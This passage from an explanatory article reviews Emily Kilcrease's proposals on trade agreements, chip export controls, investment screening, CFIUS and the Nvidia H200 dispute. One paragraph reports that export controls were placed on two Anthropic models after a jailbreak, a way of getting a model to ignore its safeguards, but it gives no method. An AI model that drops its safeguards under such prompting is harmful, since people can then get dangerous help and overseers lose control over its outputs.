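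Kilcrease and Gertz did not present this as a prediction. The players were trade experts, who may find such a bargain more attractive than elected leaders do. But the game's outcome closely resembles what Kilcrease later proposed to USTR, her former employer.

She made a similar case for North America on 3 December 2025, at a hearing on the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which was due for review in 2026. In *Oral Statement of Emily Kilcrease*, Kilcrease (2025) argued that the first aim should be to keep the agreement stable and predictable, because companies will not make long-term investments if the rules keep changing. The second should be to add commitments on economic security. Each country would maintain strong export controls and investment screening, give the others faster or easier treatment under those rules, and apply common tariffs to China while exempting its North American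 partners.

Her example was Mexico, which assembles servers for American AI data centres. If Mexico has weak export controls, a buyer there could more easily divert sensitive American technology to someone else. Kilcrease wanted each government to police this under its own laws, without a new North American authority.

She proposed a broader version on 5 May 2026, at a USTR hearing on countries that produce far more than their own consumers buy. USTR held the hearing under Section 301, a trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Kilcrease (2026), in *Oral Statement of Emily Kilcrease*, said that American tariffs had mostly pushed Chinese goods into other markets. In 2025 the US trade deficit with China was the smallest since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but China's surplus with the world reached a record. American manufacturers protected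 from Chinese competition at home might therefore still lose customers abroad.

Kilcrease therefore wanted binding agreements among close partners, each covering a strategic sector such as semiconductors, medicines, electric vehicles or steel. She and Gertz proposed this in written comments to USTR. For semiconductors, one of her main concerns was "foundational" chips, the older types used in products such as cars and appliances. China had doubled its share of global capacity to make them in recent years and accounted for more than half of planned expansion. Its factories were running at normal rates, so this might not count as excess capacity, but Kilcrease thought depending on China for these chips was dangerous either way.

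If a Japanese carmaker can buy a Chinese chip for 20 percent less than an American one, an American tariff on Chinese chips does not affect the carmaker's choice, because it is buying the chip in Japan. Under a sectoral agreement, Japan would put a tariff on the Chinese chip and let the American one in without one, and the United States would do the same for Japanese chips. The members could also favour one another's chips in government purchasing and set common security rules.

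The main objection is that too few countries might join, because their companies would pay more for chips and China could retaliate. Without enough large buyers, factories outside China would still struggle to compete. Kilcrease's answer was to offer members low or no American tariffs on the goods covered, as long as they adopted common standards and common tariffs on outsiders, particularly China.

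That is a real incentive, but it depends on whether other governments trust the offer. Her April report found that countries had made deals with Trump to lower their tariffs and then faced new tariff threats. A binding agreement would be more reassuring than the informal deals, and the administration was already negotiating one on critical minerals. Even so, a government considering higher tariffs on China would have good reason to want the American tariff cuts first.

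### Testimony to Congress and the US-China Commission

Besides the two USTR hearings, Kilcrease has testified at least three times since joining CNAS. The first time was before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China.

| Date | Body | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Investment security and China's pursuit of defence technology |
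| January 2024 | Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Economic security strategy and the agencies that carry it out |
| 30 January 2024 | House Financial Services Subcommittee on National Security, Illicit Finance, and International Financial Institutions | Limits on American investment in China |

CNAS published Kilcrease's written statement for the House subcommittee hearing as *Principles and Policy Options for Designing Better Investment Barriers* (2024). SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, summarized the hearing in *Better Investment Barriers* (2024). Kilcrease appeared with Thomas Feddo, a former Treasury official who had overseen CFIUS, and Richard Ashooh of the chip equipment maker Lam Research. Democrats praised President Biden's executive order on investment in China, while Republicans worried that a new system would be expensive and slow.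 Kilcrease supported targeted controls but wanted Congress to put them into law, partly because a later president could cancel an executive order.

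## What does she argue about AI chips, export controls and investment in China?

Kilcrease supports strict controls on the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, but she doubts that the United States can keep those controls effective on its own. Many of her proposals are meant to make the controls last by bringing in allies, funding enforcement and checking whether each rule works. She also wants narrow limits on investments in China that export controls don't cover.

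### How the Huawei rule works

The 2020 foreign direct product rule for Huawei depends on how a company makes a chip. Suppose Huawei designs a phone chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. An older American rule would let TSMC ship the chip without a licence if it contained no controlled American content. Under the 2020 rule, TSMC needs a licence because it used American machines or design software.

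The May 2020 version of the rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies. In August BIS extended the rule to almost any chip made with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

BIS writes each foreign direct product rule for a particular target, so there are several. Kilcrease told the Senate Banking Committee in January 2024 that these rules work best for chips and would fail in an industry whose factories can run without American machines.

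Kilcrease told the senators that "once a tool has been developed, governments tend to use it". After the Huawei rule, BIS wrote similar rules in 2022 for Russia and then for China's AI and supercomputing industries.

### Her doubts about these rules

In 2024 Kilcrease was not convinced that the export controls were working as intended. Russia was still getting a worrying number of Western chips. Huawei had invested more in its own chips, and in late 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The processor was years behind the best foreign chips, but more advanced than the October 2022 controls were meant to let China produce.

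Enforcing export controls is difficult because the seller, the buyer and the product can all be foreign. In 2024, for example, researchers found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor. It matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS has to detect such sales between foreign companies, which is one reason Kilcrease wanted it to post more officers abroad.

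Allied governments also resent American attempts to regulate their companies. A chip factory can legally escape the rules by replacing its American machines with Dutch or Japanese ones. Switching could take years, but American toolmakers would then lose customers well beyond China, and BIS would lose its authority over the factory. The Netherlands and Japan now have their own controls on selling advanced equipment to China, but these don't stop a factory in Taiwan or South Korea from switching suppliers.

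Kilcrease wanted Congress to require an evaluation of how Chinese companies get around the rules, whether the rules speed up Chinese innovation, and what they cost American firms. She did not ask Congress to abolish the rules.

### More money for BIS

The BIS budget grew from $101 million in 2012 (about $133 million after adjusting for inflation) to $191 million in 2023. Kilcrease warned that this growth was misleading because much of it went to new duties, such as regulating imports of information technology. The Biden administration requested $222 million for 2024. Congress provided about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, 23 percent more than in 2023 before adjusting for inflation.

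Over the same period, BIS had taken on much of the American response to both Russia and China, and one official joked that its staff had more work than time.

Kilcrease also wanted BIS to spend the money on staff who could read Chinese and understand the technology, regular reviews of the Commerce Control List, and an office to measure whether controls work. She cited a proposal by CNAS's AI researchers to spend $10 million to $12 million on a registry of AI chips and random checks on where they end up.

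Kilcrease also asked Congress to study whether BIS could release more data on controlled exports to China, perhaps as totals that would protect individual companies. Exporters already have to report every shipment to China of an item on the control list, but BIS publishes almost none of this data. Outside researchers have to estimate the trade from tariff codes, which don't match the export control categories.

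### Have the chip controls worked?

In April 2026, Kilcrease judged the controls on AI chips and chipmaking a success, but only by short-term and fairly narrow measures, and still thought them hard to enforce. She counts measures that limit what a country can do as economic pressure, even if nobody expects its government to change course. By that standard, the controls can succeed even if Beijing continues its chip programme, as long as China has fewer and worse AI chips than it would without them.

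The low estimates of Huawei's output support her on this, but they are less useful for judging how many chips China can get. Feith told senators in June 2026 that, judging by recent news of smuggling and loopholes, China had obtained large amounts of the most advanced American AI technology.

Critics argue that export controls also push China to become self-reliant sooner. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argued that the controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

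Kilcrease accepts much of this. Two of her nine principles are that the target will always adapt and that officials should keep adjusting the pressure as it does. On this view, the controls give the United States time, and their value depends on how much time they give and how the United States uses it.

It is hard to say how much of China's effort to make its own chips was caused by the controls. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, well before the Huawei restrictions, so it would have pursued self-reliance anyway. But many Chinese companies had preferred foreign suppliers because their products were better. The controls gave those companies a much stronger reason to buy from Chinese suppliers than government subsidies alone had.

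In 2024, Kilcrease's verdict on American policy for advanced chips was "So far, so good", but she warned that it encouraged China to invest in older kinds of chips. Export controls could not solve that problem because China already had the technology. This helps explain her later interest in tariffs and trade agreements.

### Has she changed her mind?

In December 2022, Kilcrease and Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist who studies investment policy, published *The Illusion of Controls* in Foreign Affairs. Its subtitle predicted that unilateral attempts to contain China's technology ambitions would fail. The United States had just restricted chip exports without its main allies. Kilcrease and Bauerle Danzman argued that countries "cannot easily weaponize interdependence", especially in supply chains.

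Their prediction was about controls that the United States imposed alone, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the success rating in 2026. If only American companies stop selling, foreign competitors can take their place. Kilcrease's standard example is satellites. After the United States restricted its own exports, European firms helped China, so American companies lost revenue and China still got the technology.

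A week after the Foreign Affairs essay, she published an article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, on how to win allied support for the chip controls. Soon afterwards, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, so the policy she had criticised had changed by the time she rated it.

She was still cautious about that agreement in *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025), an interview with the same magazine, calling it a political success but only "a single tactical victory". Japan and the Netherlands had never matched all the American rules, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

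She seems to view the results more favourably now, since a success rating is more positive than anything in the 2022 essay. But her main condition has not changed, and she still expects unilateral controls to weaken over time.

### The affiliate rule and China's rare earths

China showed in 2025 that it could use similar rules against the United States. Until that September, a listing on the Entity List did not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries, so a listed Chinese electronics group could order American parts through a legally separate subsidiary. On 29 September, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. This affected thousands of firms, and exporters had to find out who owned their customers.

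On 9 October, China announced much broader export controls on rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, weapons and factory equipment. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. Under the new rules, some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Others would need one if their makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology, a requirement similar to an American foreign direct product rule.

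President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, then met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October. The American Conservative reported that under the one-year truce that followed, Beijing agreed to suspend its retaliation, including the rare-earth restrictions, in return for lower American tariffs. The United States also suspended the affiliate rule for a year from 10 November, but did not agree to sell China its most advanced chips.

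The affiliate rule probably wasn't China's only motive, since China may have wanted leverage before the meeting anyway. But the United States closed an obvious loophole and reopened it six weeks later because China controlled materials that American factories could not quickly replace. The episode supports Kilcrease's later advice to judge the overall balance of economic power before relying on a single chokepoint.

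### American investment in China

Kilcrease and Danzman proposed a design for outbound investment controls in *Sand in the Silicon*, a September 2022 report for CNAS and the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. They argued that the controls should focus on investments that bring expertise as well as money, go into critical technologies, and could help China develop capabilities that matter for American security. Kilcrease summarised the proposal in her 2024 Senate testimony.

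An American venture capital firm that joins the board of a Chinese chip start-up and helps it hire engineers would meet all three tests. A pension fund that owns a tiny share of a large Chinese chipmaker through an index fund would normally fail the first, because it brings no expertise.

She proposed four kinds of rule:

- Investors would have to notify the government of certain deals, because officials did not know enough about where American money was going.
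- The government would ban investment in Chinese firms that make the most sensitive technologies, including military items and advanced chips that Americans may not export to China.
- It would ban all investment in certain named companies. An existing list of Chinese military-linked companies restricted only trading in public securities, so an American could still buy a private stake.
- It would restrict investment in technology meant for military, intelligence or mass surveillance uses.

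President Biden's 2023 executive order broadly matched this plan, but Kilcrease thought its ban on AI investments would block almost none of them. The ban covered software designed "exclusively" for military, intelligence or surveillance purposes, whereas the most capable AI models have both civilian and military uses. For example, it would not apply if a Chinese laboratory built a model that could both help plan missile strikes and write emails.

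The final Treasury rules largely fixed this. They also cover AI systems that the developer intends for those uses, and they ban investment in developers of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, whatever its purpose. The largest models were trained with roughly that much computation when Treasury wrote the rules.

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law, as Kilcrease had urged, and added supercomputing and hypersonic weapons technology. It gave Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The law also lets the president freeze the assets of some Chinese defence and surveillance companies. Kilcrease had advised keeping sanctions that severe for a crisis rather than using them for investment policy, because they could escalate the conflict and give China more reason to avoid the dollar.

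### Changes to CFIUS

Kilcrease wanted CFIUS to focus more on emerging technology and less on problems that other laws should handle. CFIUS's power over small ownership stakes depends partly on the export control lists, so she proposed a separate category of "technologies controlled for investment purposes". CFIUS would have a year to define it, starting from the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies. Its extra powers over these technologies would apply only to investors from competitor nations.

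Her main example was a company developing advanced AI. An investor who never copies the model could still influence how the company guards against cyberattacks or weapons research, because these decisions depend on the people in charge. Congress does not appear to have adopted the new category.

She also thought CFIUS was spending too much time on personal data. Without a national privacy law, it was protecting people's data only when the company holding it had a foreign investor. The United States still has no comprehensive privacy law, but other rules now cover part of this gap. In 2024 Congress barred data brokers from selling sensitive data to China and other adversaries, and since April 2025 the Justice Department has restricted bulk data transfers to them.

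Kilcrease was also concerned that CFIUS sometimes imposed conditions on buyers from allied countries, such as those in Europe, because they did a lot of business in China. She suspected that this was becoming more common, since the number of agreements imposing conditions was high even though Chinese investment had fallen. She wanted CFIUS to report to Congress on whether it was discouraging allied investment. The Trump administration has moved in a similar direction, promising in February 2025 to speed up reviews for trusted allied investors and cut back open-ended conditions.

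### Controls on cloud computing and AI models

In January 2024, Kilcrease noted that officials were considering export controls on cloud computing. A Chinese company can avoid a ban on buying chips by renting time on them in another country. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a regulation to restrict this kind of remote access. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) is about that regulation.

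The government had already gone further in June, when it imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off access to both. According to Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, the government acted because of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported.

Less than a week later, The Christian Science Monitor featured Kilcrease in Babcock's article on Anthropic and the government. The controls went well beyond the chip rules she had described in 2024. That year she called for a full review of the Commerce Control List, including whether it should cover more AI technology, with advice from intelligence agencies and independent experts as well as industry. Such a review would give companies more warning than a sudden order after a release.

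### The H200 and the Nvidia affair

President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and help pay for Nvidia's research. Opponents think the chips would relieve China's most serious shortage in AI.

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Lawfare explained that Beijing was partly responsible, because it approved imports of the chips while also holding them back. By mid-March the administration had issued its first licence. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks had reviewed the licence and thought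 it could harm national security.

Kilcrease's colleague Janet Egan criticised the policy in TaiwanPlus' *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026). She said it was "virtually impossible" to prevent military use of advanced chips once they were in China. The country-wide controls of 2022 were based on the same reasoning.

The dispute grew in November 2026, after allegations that Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that lawmakers called for investigations of the company, new limits on chip exports and closer oversight of the Commerce Department. Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri, who directs CNAS's technology programme, responded with two commentaries, *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress* and *The Real Nvidia Scandal*.

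Some measures before Congress resemble ones she suggested in 2024. One bill would require location trackers on certain chips, and she had told senators to consider mechanisms built into chips that show where companies use them. She had also asked Congress to check whether the officials who decide on export licences get enough help from intelligence agencies, a question that became more pressing after the allegations about Huang.

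Castro (2026) argued in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. He preferred targeted enforcement. His objection to a broad new export ban is reasonable, but it applies less to better tracking and a larger BIS staff, which would help the government enforce existing rules.

Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December, and he was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later, Marketplace reported. Kilcrease had advised the Senate committee in 2024 to spend more on BIS and find out which of its controls were working.
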